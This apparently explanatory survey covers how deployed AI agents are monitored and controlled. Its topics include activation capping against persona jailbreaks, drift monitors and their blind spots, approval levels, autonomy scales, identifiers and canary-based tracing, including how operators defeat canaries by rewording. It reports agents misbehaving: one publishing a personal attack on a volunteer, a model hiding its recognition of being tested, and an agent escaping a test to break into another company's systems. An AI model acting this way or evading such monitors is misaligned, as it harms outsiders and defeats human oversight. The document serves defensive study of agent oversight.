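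Activation capping is their correction. For every token, the program measures the position along the axis and intervenes only if it is below a set minimum, τ. If v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, the rule is:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the minimum is 2. If an activation's reading is 3, the expression in brackets is 0, so nothing changes. If the reading is 1, the expression is −1, and the program adds one unit of v, which raises the reading to 2. Unlike most steering, which is applied all the time, capping acts only when the reading is below the minimum.

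The researchers calibrated the floor on 912,000 answers per model and got the best results at the 25th percentile, roughly the default assistant's average. They had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They tested capping against 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. A cut of that size would still leave roughly three in ten jailbreaks working.

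The capped models behaved better in replays of the worrying conversations. Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions, and it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously.

The evidence has gaps for anyone who runs agents. Lu and colleagues tested conversations with simulated users, not agents working with tools. None of the models was among the most capable at the time or used the long written reasoning that current agents rely on. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text don't transfer to other languages, so an agent that answers email in English and Japanese may need its floor calibrated separately for each. Distance from the assistant persona is also only moderately related to harmful replies.

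### Monitoring without access to the model

Persona vectors and capping require access to the model's activations, which an operator who rents Claude or Gemini doesn't have. Black-box monitors work from text alone. *Nautilus Compass* (Chunxiao Wang, 2026) presents one that plugs into coding agents and also works with OpenClaw. Wang uses "persona drift" broadly, to include forgetting the user's instructions or inventing agreements.

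The tool compares text with anchors, which are short sentences describing good and bad working habits. One good anchor describes checking a newly installed website by opening its live address, and a bad one describes assuming the site works because the server's status is "active". A separate model converts the anchors and the incoming text into lists of numbers so the tool can calculate their similarity. The tool averages the text's similarity to the three closest good anchors and subtracts the average for the three closest bad ones. If the averages are 0.45 for the good anchors and 0.50 for the bad ones, the result is −0.05. This is below the alarm threshold of −0.032, so the tool adds a warning to the agent's instructions for that turn.

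Nautilus Compass scores the user's prompt and never the agent's reply, which makes it closer to a detector of risky requests than a monitor of personality. It would have had little to score in the case of MJ Rathbun, whose operator mostly sent messages like "respond how you want". It would have even less when an agent works overnight from scheduled tasks.

Wang measures accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen bad prompt as worse than a randomly chosen good one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The first anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", which scored 0.51. Wang rewrote them as concrete first-person sentences about tasks, and the score rose to 0.79 with no other change. Switching to a better, multilingual model for comparing the texts added only about 0.04. A persona file like SOUL.md consists largely of maxims,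 so an operator who pasted its lines in as anchors would probably get a useless monitor.

The headline score of 0.92 is too high, because Wang reached it by adding ten anchors based on prompts the tool had misjudged and then testing on the same prompts. Wang's abstract gives a fairer figure of 0.83 for a separate set from real coding sessions, but where the paper describes that test, Wang says the numbers will come later.

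Detection also did little to change behaviour. Wang gave six commercial models 20 risky prompts each, with and without the warning, and had another model grade the replies. The overall improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The models became better at refusing to go along with invented agreements, but showed no significant change in how they handled destructive commands or passwords. Wang suspects that warnings may sometimes backfire because quoting the bad action exposes the model to it.

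### Turning internal activity into text

Persona vectors and anchors can detect only what somebody has thought to look for. Anthropic has been working on a more open-ended monitor that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

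Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't write this down. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently after release.

Training rewards the translations for accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every sentence in them is true. A commentary on the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that the translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so an auditor needs other evidence before treating a repeated theme as a finding. It also warns that if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking translations, the models might learn to produce those and the method would lose its value.

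Anthropic nevertheless considers this work more urgent than before. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns, in a *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability, that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

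### Unusual personas and rented models

An operator may not want a polite assistant. If they have set up an agent to manage their calendar in the persona of a pirate, they would not want the provider to make it act like a consultant. Distance from the default persona is a poor warning sign in such cases. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

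Monitors can allow for this by watching particular traits, such as malice, and ignoring tone. Capping may also interfere less than operators fear. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of an information broker who arranges insider trading, the capped model accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

The monitor could also compare an agent with its own intended persona. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) proposes 15 standard prompts that an operator can repeat after a model update or during a long conversation. Some prompts apply pressure, such as flattery, and are paired with a calm version of the same situation. The method scores how an agent sounds separately from what it recommends or refuses, and it needs no access to the model's internals. In early trials, 17 characters built on one model sounded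 very different but agreed on factual questions, and a sceptical and an earnest character gave much the same core advice.

But a drift monitor that compares an agent with its own specification might have raised no alarm in the MJ Rathbun case, because the attack on Shambaugh could count as consistent with the agent's persona file. Somebody has to judge whether the intended persona is acceptable, and an operator who wrote a combative one is unlikely to object to it.

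Access to the model is the other practical obstacle. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its activations and apply a cap, if they have the skill and want to, but they can also remove the cap. An operator who rents a closed model depends on the provider to take the readings. The provider can't tell from a persona file whether the operator or the agent wrote a given line, so it may not know which persona the operator intended. Each model also needs its own vectors and thresholds, so nobody could have directly compared readings from the different models that MJ Rathbun ran on.

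## The case for watching and limiting actions

People who would rather watch an agent's actions than its personality argue that it can harm someone only by doing something, so a guard on its actions can work whether the cause is a bad persona, a badly worded request or a stranger's trick. The same guard can also cover different models, because publishing an article takes the same few commands whichever model wrote it. MJ Rathbun, for example, ran on several models, but all of them had to search, write files and post through the same tools.

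Actions also leave records that people can check. If an agent reports that it has deleted an email, people can check the mail server for the message, but there is no comparable way to settle whether the agent has become more hostile. And a limit that a program enforces outside the model, like OpenClaw's lock on its protected settings, applies regardless of what the persona file contains.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that a well-trained agent still needs guards on its actions, because its behaviour can shift and become unsafe even while it stays within its permissions. Their method treats the model as a black box, so it also suits operators who rent their model.

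A limit has to let useful actions through, but a harmful action often looks just like a useful one. An action passes through several checks before it takes effect, and each check uses different information to tell the two apart.

### Permissions and credentials

The first safeguard is to limit what an agent can do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), recommends giving an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires. Its network connections should pass through a monitored gateway and, where possible, go only to approved addresses. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for what most people still call AI. They wrote mainly for organisations that train and test very capable agents, but they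 note that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them.

Suppose an agent handles its owner's appointments. If its email credential allows drafting but not sending, no persona file or message from a stranger can make it send anything with that credential. The gateway helps with scripts inside skills, which can run without the model reading them. If a script's traffic has to pass through the gateway, the operator at least has a record of where it connected.

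Someone has to choose these permissions before knowing how the agent will use them. MJ Rathbun's job included replying to comments on GitHub, and the permission that let it post polite replies also let it post insults. Removing its access to the blog would have helped, because it could not have published its attack there, but it could still have been nasty in the comment thread. The agencies also warn designers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a limit that isn't properly enforced may not hold for long.

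Credentials for agents are still being worked out. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents.

### Checks before a tool call

Within those permissions, a program can check each tool call before running it. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for business agents, checks calls against written policies. A policy might refuse any payment of $5,000 or more without a second approval. These checks are quick and always give the same result for the same call.

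This kind of check uses only the current call and the agent's identity, not the history of earlier calls. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination within half an hour, at a company where payments of $5,000 need two approvals. Each transfer passes the check and $24,000 leaves the account, though a human bookkeeper would probably have questioned the pattern by the third transfer.

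Rules also work much better on amounts and addresses than on meaning. A program can easily check whether an email is going outside the company, but deciding whether the email is cruel, or whether a blog post about a volunteer is fair, requires judgement that a rule can't provide.

### Human approval

For steps that nobody can undo, such as sending, publishing, paying or permanently deleting, the program can hold the call until a person agrees. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for banks that run many connected agents, grade human involvement on five levels:

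| Level | What people do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approve every action |
| 2 | Can step in, but the action goes ahead after a time limit |
| 3 | Review the collected logs once a day |
| 4 | Look only at exceptions that the system passes to them |
| 5 | Review no individual actions |

Only the first level guarantees that someone checks before the agent acts. The second gives no more protection than the fifth while the operator is asleep.

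A person reviewing an agent's actions can use judgement that a rule lacks. Almost anyone who read MJ Rathbun's draft about Shambaugh would have understood that it was an attack, and that it wouldn't help an operator who wanted bugs fixed. But the approver needs to understand what they are approving. The agent Ash asked before resetting its email setup, and the researcher said yes. The researcher might have answered differently if the request had stated the consequence ("this disconnects your email and may not delete the message").

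Approval also requires someone who is willing to review the agent's actions, and MJ Rathbun's operator wasn't. Even willing reviewers struggle with volume. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), cites the worry that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring, and reports practitioners' view that a human in the loop raises costs. Someone who has just approved forty harmless file reads is unlikely to study the next request closely. That is a good reason to require approval only for irreversible steps.

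### Behavioural drift as a measurement

Drift within the permitted range gets past all of these guards, so a monitor has to compare the whole run with an earlier period.

The usual method sorts actions into a few kinds and counts them. Suppose that during its first month, 70% of an agent's tool calls read something, 25% edit a file and 5% send a message. In a later week the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence turns this change into one number. If q is the old share of each kind of action and p is the new share, then:

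D = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all kinds of action

| Kind of action | Old share (q) | New share (p) | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.224 |
| Editing | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.045 |
| Sending | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.832 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.563 |

The divergence is about 0.56 nats (using natural logarithms), or 0.81 bits (using base 2). Two identical patterns give 0. The number can be read as evidence per action. If the agent has switched to the new pattern, ten actions will typically be about 280 times more likely under the new pattern than under the old one, because their divergences add up to about 5.63 nats and e to the power 5.63 is about 280.

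Reading fell by 30 percentage points and sending rose by 35, but sending accounts for the whole positive total because it rose eightfold. The formula gives most weight to actions that used to be rare, which is useful in an alarm. The direction of the comparison also matters, since measuring the old pattern from the new one gives only 0.34 nats.

If an agent had never sent a message, the formula would divide by zero. RiskGate, the program Marín and Chaudhary designed around this measurement, avoids this by adding a small amount to each count. In one of their examples, an agent that has taken three kinds of action 70, 20 and 10 times gets reference shares of 0.689, 0.204 and 0.107.

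### Where to set the threshold

Even an agent that hasn't changed will send more messages in some weeks than in others, so the alarm needs a threshold above ordinary variation. RiskGate simulates 5,000 windows of activity from the old pattern, calculates how far each one diverges from it, and sets the threshold at a level that only a small chosen share exceed. By default it allows false alarms in 1% of windows, with 0.5% for its measurement of tool calls and 0.5% for its separate measurement of transaction outcomes.

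RiskGate looks at the last 200 tool calls. For the agent in the example, this method would set the threshold at roughly 0.03 nats, and the shift of 0.56 is nearly twenty times that. With only the last 20 calls, the threshold would be around ten times higher because small samples vary so much, and a moderate change would be indistinguishable from random variation. A long window picks up smaller changes but takes longer to fill with new behaviour. An agent that sends messages in 40% of its calls will have sent about 80 by the time a 200-call window contains only the new pattern.

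This controls only the alarms that come from chance. If the owner has asked the agent to send out invitations to a conference, then 40% sending is what the owner wanted, but the divergence is still 0.56 because it measures any change, including one the owner asked for. The operator can start a new reference period whenever the agent's task changes, or keep a separate one for each task. Letting the reference update itself is risky, even though it looks easier, because the reference would slowly come to include the drift it is meant to reveal.

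The measurement can also stay the same while an agent misbehaves. An agent that keeps its usual mix of actions but writes crueller emails has a divergence of zero. MJ Rathbun's normal work was searching, writing and posting, and the attack on Shambaugh only added a few more of these actions, so an alarm based on kinds of action would probably not have gone off.

### RiskGate

RiskGate combines drift measurement with fixed rules and a stop switch. Every proposed action goes through a series of checks. Any check can block the action, and no later check can reverse the block. If the agent's overall condition gets worse, an automatic controller tightens the thresholds. If it can't tighten them any further and the agent is at the edge of its acceptable range, the controller stops the agent. The controller can never loosen the thresholds, which protects against anyone persuading the system to loosen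 them, but also means that thresholds that are too strict stay that way until a human changes the settings.

Marín and Chaudhary have a working program but no measured results. They calculated by hand how it would respond in two invented cases. In the case of the five transfers, the divergence was about 0.002 bits after the fourth, against a threshold of 0.085, so the drift alarm would have missed the fraud. A separate sequence rule caught it by flagging three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the approval limit but together exceed it. As written, the rule already applies at the third transfer, and it isn't clear why the example lets the payments continue to the fifth.

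In the second case, an agent screens loan applications and gradually blocks more people from a minority group. The controller steps in after 300 applications, while an ordinary statistical test would have raised an alarm at about 408. The designers also chose the input numbers here, so the lead of 108 applications illustrates the idea but doesn't measure its performance.

Marín and Chaudhary also judged how well RiskGate would cover each of the eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues documented in OpenClaw agents. They rated coverage as high for two failures (both involving runaway use of resources), partial for eight and low for one. One of the eight, an agent that broadcast libellous claims, is the closest match to the MJ Rathbun case. These ratings are modest, even though Marín and Chaudhary had the most reason to be generous.

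Their handling of false alarms also needs another look. They say they would rather overestimate risk than underestimate it, but the component that adjusts the thresholds penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly.

### Comparing an agent's stated reasons

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose tracking the reasoning that an agent writes down before each action, because they think counting outcomes can miss changes in why the agent acts. A bank's agent might approve 73% of credit applications two months in a row but for different reasons each month, and the new reasons might be easier to exploit.

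The bank first collects examples of acceptable reasoning, at least 500 for its most important agents, and people check at least a tenth of them. A separate model converts each example into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the baseline. In use, the monitor averages the latest 100 pieces of reasoning in the same way and measures the angle between the two averages:

drift = 1 − cosine of the angle

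If both averages point the same way, the drift is 0. If the reading is slightly above the threshold, the system sends a sample of the reasoning to a human reviewer while the agent keeps running. If the reading is more than one and a half times the threshold, or a smaller excess lasts too long, the system takes the agent offline and blocks the agents that depend on it. Separating these responses is sensible because reviewing a sample takes little effort, while taking an agent offline can stop a business process.

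The test simulated 17 agents without running a language model, using random lists of numbers in place of their reasoning. The monitor flagged all seven agents that the researchers had altered to drift and none of the other ten. But the added drift was large, with readings 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the method would handle slow or subtle change.

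The more useful finding is that a common shortcut for setting the threshold makes it much too strict. The shortcut splits the 500 baseline examples into two halves and measures how much the halves differ by chance. In use, though, the monitor compares 500 examples with only 100, and the smaller sample is noisier. The random variation depends on 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the two sample sizes, which gives 0.008 for the halves (1/250 + 1/250) and 0.012 in use (1/500 + 1/100). In the simulation, the shortcut wrongly flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the top tier. Matching the sample sizes fixed the problem.

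Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat the reading as a reason for review, not as proof. A new version of the model also makes the baseline meaningless, so they propose suspending the agent and building a new baseline. A bank might accept that, but a hobbyist almost certainly wouldn't.

### Correcting an agent while it works

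An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. The simplest response is to pause the agent while a person reviews the record, although a pause can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email. Another option, which researchers have tested on real agents, is to correct the agent and let it continue.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built a system called LivePlan for agents that fix software bugs. Once the agent has chosen its next step, LivePlan uses fixed rules to check for ten warning signs before the step runs. If the sign is serious, such as submitting a repair without testing it or repeating the same action in a loop, LivePlan holds back the action and gives the agent advice. Other signs, such as spending a long time reading code, may be reasonable behaviour, so LivePlan lets the action go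 ahead with advice attached. The advice comes from a stock message or, if the last tailored advice was at least five steps ago, from a second language model.

Liu and colleagues kept the rules separate from the adviser on purpose. They argue that a model asked both to find a problem and to suggest a remedy has a tendency to find one. Their comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repair tasks, supports this. It shows the share of tasks each agent completed:

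| Agent's model | No help | Stock messages only | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

On an easier set of tasks, LivePlan raised the success rate by 5.0 to 11.2 percentage points. It added only a few cents to the cost of each task. Across the three models, agents using LivePlan failed 11 difficult tasks that they had completed without help, compared with 44 for the adviser that gave advice every five steps. Some of these failures are due to chance, because the same agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time.

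It is encouraging that LivePlan had more effect than Nautilus Compass, whose warnings hardly changed what models did. One likely reason is that LivePlan can block an action, so the agent can't just read the warning and go ahead. But after five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed to avoid stalling the work. On the harder tasks, serious warning signs still appeared in about 34% of finished runs, down from 56%. In nearly all the cases where LivePlan seemed to make things worse, its advice was right but the agent didn't follow it.

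These results measure whether agents finish their work, and an agent could follow a repair plan perfectly while harming someone. The three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, and the strongest of the three gained the least. Still, the basic design would carry over to safety, with a rule about publishing personal information replacing the one about untested code, and no limit on how many actions can be blocked.

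### Monitoring agents in actual use

AI companies see more of how their models are used than any single operator does, because they serve many operators. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, reports aggregate patterns in how people use Claude. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and that they can't definitively determine what a user intended by a request. They also caution that Clio's findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

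For agents in particular, Rao and colleagues quote a prediction by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", a model that is slightly weaker or costs more to run, so that people can still follow what the agent is doing. A company under pressure from competitors has an obvious reason not to accept it.

The NIST report is the broadest account of how monitoring works in practice. In 2025 the institute held three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants asked basic questions about how to establish a baseline, how far a system should depart from it before anyone acts, and how to detect drift at all. Logs were scattered across services, which makes it hard to reconstruct one agent's run. Some said it was unclear what should happen after a monitor finds an anomaly.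 Others pointed out that customers have to be willing to pay for monitoring, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

These are complaints and opinions, not measurements of how often monitoring fails, and they date from before OpenClaw was widely used. But they make RiskGate's thresholds look optimistic. A divergence of 0.56 is easy to calculate if all the actions are in one log and somebody has recorded a month of normal behaviour.

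NIST has since moved from describing the problem to recommending practices. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026). In their joint guidance of October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA address some of the workshop complaints. They tell organisations to decide in advance what counts as an incident and how severe it is, to practise their response, and to build ways of blocking or terminating an agent quickly. They also tell organisations to test and protect the monitors themselves, and to check that containment works before letting an agent resume. Another recommendation is to set up a channel where outsiders can report what an agent has done to them, which would have helped Shambaugh. All of these recommendations are voluntary, and NIST's *Workshop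 on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

The guidance also defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instruction doesn't qualify, because somebody instructed it. Under this definition, the attack on Shambaugh could be a control incident if MJ Rathbun acted alone, but not if the operator ordered it. The commands that published the article would be the same in both cases, so a record of the agent's actions has to include the instructions it received.

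## The case for controlling release: limits on autonomy, and agents that can be traced

Drift alarms and approval steps protect outsiders only if the operator installs them, and an operator as inattentive as MJ Rathbun's probably wouldn't. Some researchers therefore want controls earlier, when someone builds or releases an agent. One group argues that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Another would allow release if outsiders can trace each agent to whoever is responsible for it.

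### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people hand over to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Their scale ranks systems by how much the model decides:

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
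|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own text | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool the program runs, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

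They want developers to avoid only the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

To compare the levels, they collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they judged whether more autonomy brings more benefit, more risk or both. They concluded that the risks to privacy, safety and security all grow with autonomy.

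Their reasoning is clearest on security. At the first four levels, developers choose which code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that no developer foresaw. Mistakes also accumulate when nobody checks between steps. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 100 unchecked steps have about a 63% chance of including at least one mistake.

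Mitchell and colleagues also point to nuclear false alarms. In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared different warning systems.

This case rests on examples and published claims, not on measurements of how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but they also say that agents become more helpful at each higher level because they need less guidance. Supporters of human-level AI, which some expect to be fully autonomous, hope it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

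Their dividing line is also hard to apply to agents already in use. OpenClaw can write and run a script, so it arguably reaches the top level unless a sandbox confines it. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "full autonomy", which one scale in the survey reserves for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

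A bigger difficulty is that an agent at a lower level of autonomy can still do serious harm. MJ Rathbun needed only search and posting tools to research Shambaugh and publish an article about him. A multi-step agent with those tools could have done the same without writing any code.

### Autonomy in degrees

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability and where it works. Their scale defines five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the scale and describes each level. At the first level, the user directs every action. At the second, the user and the agent plan and act together. At the third, the agent leads but consults the user about preferences. At the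 fourth, it asks only for approval in specified risky situations. At the fifth, the user can only watch. Under the framework, each higher level requires stricter controls.

On this view, a very capable model can still have little autonomy, and an operator can get useful work from it without giving it the highest level. Operators can also set different levels for different tasks, for instance by letting an agent fix code alone but requiring approval for anything it writes about a person. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may carry it out. Its levels run from observing to proposing, acting after human approval, acting alone within limits, and delegating to other agents.

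A scale of autonomy describes how people use agents better than a single line between safe and unsafe ones. But an agent's level is very easy to raise after release. MJ Rathbun's operator moved the agent towards the top of the scale just by telling it to respond without asking, while its model and tools stayed the same.

Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates" to govern how agents behave. Websites and other agents could use a certificate to check how much independence an agent has. Chan and colleagues discuss certificates more generally and warn that claims about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated the longer the agent runs. They also cite the discouraging precedent of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably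 because dishonest sites had more to gain from the badge.

### Agents that nobody is watching

At the top of these scales, the user can still watch the agent but may stop doing so. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, warned about this in a 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". In October, he expanded on the warning in a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024).

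Zittrain worries about systems that work out their own way to reach a general goal, act in the world outside a chat window, and keep going without further human effort. He calls the last feature "set-it-and-forget-it". Whoever started such an agent may be long gone, and someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance. In one of his examples, a person with a grudge spends $500 on a bot that poses as hundreds of critics and makes somebody miserable wherever they appear online. The attacks continue after the person who paid for them has forgotten the quarrel. Zittrain described this 16 months before MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

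Zittrain proposes that an agent should stop after a certain number of steps until a human revives it. He borrows the idea from the internet, where each packet of data carries a "time to live", the number of hops it may make between routers. A router discards a packet that has no hops left, so lost packets don't circulate forever. Some kinds of agent could have a larger allowance, but a label showing an allowance of a million steps would make others wonder what the agent was for.

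Limiting an agent's number of steps has different effects from setting an end date. With an allowance of 500 steps, an agent that takes one step a minute would run out in a little over eight hours, while one that takes ten steps a day would last 50 days. The busiest agents would therefore get the most frequent checks, which seems right. But an agent that does almost nothing could remain on a forgotten server for years with working passwords.

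The internet's version of this counter works because other people's routers update it. On a self-hosted agent, the counter would be on the operator's own machine, and the operator could reset it or write a script that revives the agent automatically. A model provider could count calls to its model instead, but it might struggle to tell where one agent's run ends and another's begins. Even an honest operator might revive the agent without checking what it had done.

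*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets a time limit on each permission instead of on the whole agent. Each permission specifies a resource, an operation, any conditions and a time to live, after which the system removes the permission. If an agent passes a permission to a helper, the helper's version can't last longer than the original. For example, an agent with permission to post in a forum for 24 hours could give a helper the same permission for six hours, but not for a week. This would deal with the forgotten server, because the agent's permissions would lapse even if it did nothing. It would also limit how long a hijacker could use them.

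### Identifiers for agents

Zittrain also wants agents to carry labels, and like Chan and colleagues he compares them to licence plates. To encourage labelling, he suggests that the law could cap the liability of people who label their agents. Unlabelled agents would attract suspicion, for example from a pizza chain that receives an anonymous order for a thousand pizzas. A cap would probably persuade some companies to use labels, but anyone whose losses exceeded it would have to bear the rest.

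Chan and colleagues set out what such labels would need. Someone first has to verify the identity of a person or company, then link it to the agent or its actions. The agent would carry a unique identifier, cryptographically protected against copying. The identifier would belong to one instance, an installation with its own memory, tools and history, because two copies of the same program can behave very differently. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name and release it only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators.

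An identifier could help a platform see that an agent it has just blocked has also caused trouble elsewhere. It could also link a group of helper agents to the agent that started them. Login tokens can't do this because each works for only one service, and internet addresses are unreliable because several people may share one.

Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate ways for agents to access websites and other services. If a harmful instruction started spreading from agent to agent, a service could shut off its agent channel and stay open to people. They suggest making these channels faster and easier to use than the routes people use, to encourage agents to choose them. In early 2025 they warned that this incentive might not last because agents were getting better at using ordinary websites, which many agents now use routinely.

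A single operator can benefit from an approval step straight away, but identifiers only work if other parties recognise them. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* similarly argues that no company can secure agents alone and that security requires the kind of cooperation that underpins the internet.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of a much stricter identifier. The owner first stores biometric data, such as a fingerprint, in the agent's security settings, and the agent checks this data so that only the owner can activate it. The owner then verifies their legal identity and registers the agent on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly alter. The registration publicly links the agent to its owner without publishing the owner's personal details. When the agent deals with another party, it supplies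 a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program, and proof that the owner authorised it to act. The other party can check the first proof in milliseconds without seeing the program's private data.

Proof that an agent is running its registered program is an improvement on ordinary passwords and keys, which prove only that someone has them. It is less clear how this would work for an agent that is supposed to change. If the registration covers the persona file, the agent would need to register again after every edit. If it doesn't, the proof would still be valid after the agent had rewritten its own character. A registered agent running the correct program can also still obey a malicious email.

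The main weakness of all these identifiers is that they depend on operators cooperating. A bank would probably register its agents, but someone who wants to run a bot without being held responsible for it has a strong reason not to.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace agents without requiring anything from their operators. The method uses the records that operators leave with a provider when they rent a model. The victim sees the agent's actions and the provider sees the account, but neither can match the two alone. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, even that company had no standard way to tell from the attack that OpenAI was responsible.

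The method connects the two sides with a canary, a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it. The simplest canary is a reference code in a support message. For example, if an agent keeps emailing a small shop to demand a refund for an order that doesn't exist, the shop could put the code in its reply.

1. The shop reports the agent to an authorised party, such as the police or its email company's abuse team. That party sends the agent a polite reply with a new case number, RMA-7T4Q19.
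2. The authorised party notes that the agent received the reply at 14:03. It gives the code to each participating model provider and asks for a search from 13:58 to 14:08, which allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. Each provider searches the text that customers' programs sent to its models in those ten minutes. The agent had to pass the reply to its model to answer it, so one provider finds the code in its logs, linked to a session and an account.
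4. That provider reviews the match. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or give the details to investigators through the proper legal process.

Every participating provider searches its logs, so an operator gains little by switching between them. Because the window is short, each provider has to search only the sessions active at the time.

In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation and every code they planted in practice websites' responses to a hacking agent. Codes can get lost if the agent's program shortens or summarises a page before the model reads it. When a second language model extracted the text of web pages, codes in the eight best positions survived more than 60% of the time.

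This is probably enough to trace careless operators, who have no reason to filter incoming messages. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, but the agent checked for replies on GitHub, so a code in a maintainer's comment might have led to an account.

### Operators who try to hide

An operator who knows about the method can have a program reword every incoming message, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore developed a second kind of canary that survives rewording, based on features such as the topic, the writer's mood or the layout of a page. Anger alone is too common in messages to identify a canary, so each canary uses a secret combination of features, such as five at once, which is rarer. The provider uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise these features, and reports any session that contains enough of them.

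| Test | Features required | Marked sessions found | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
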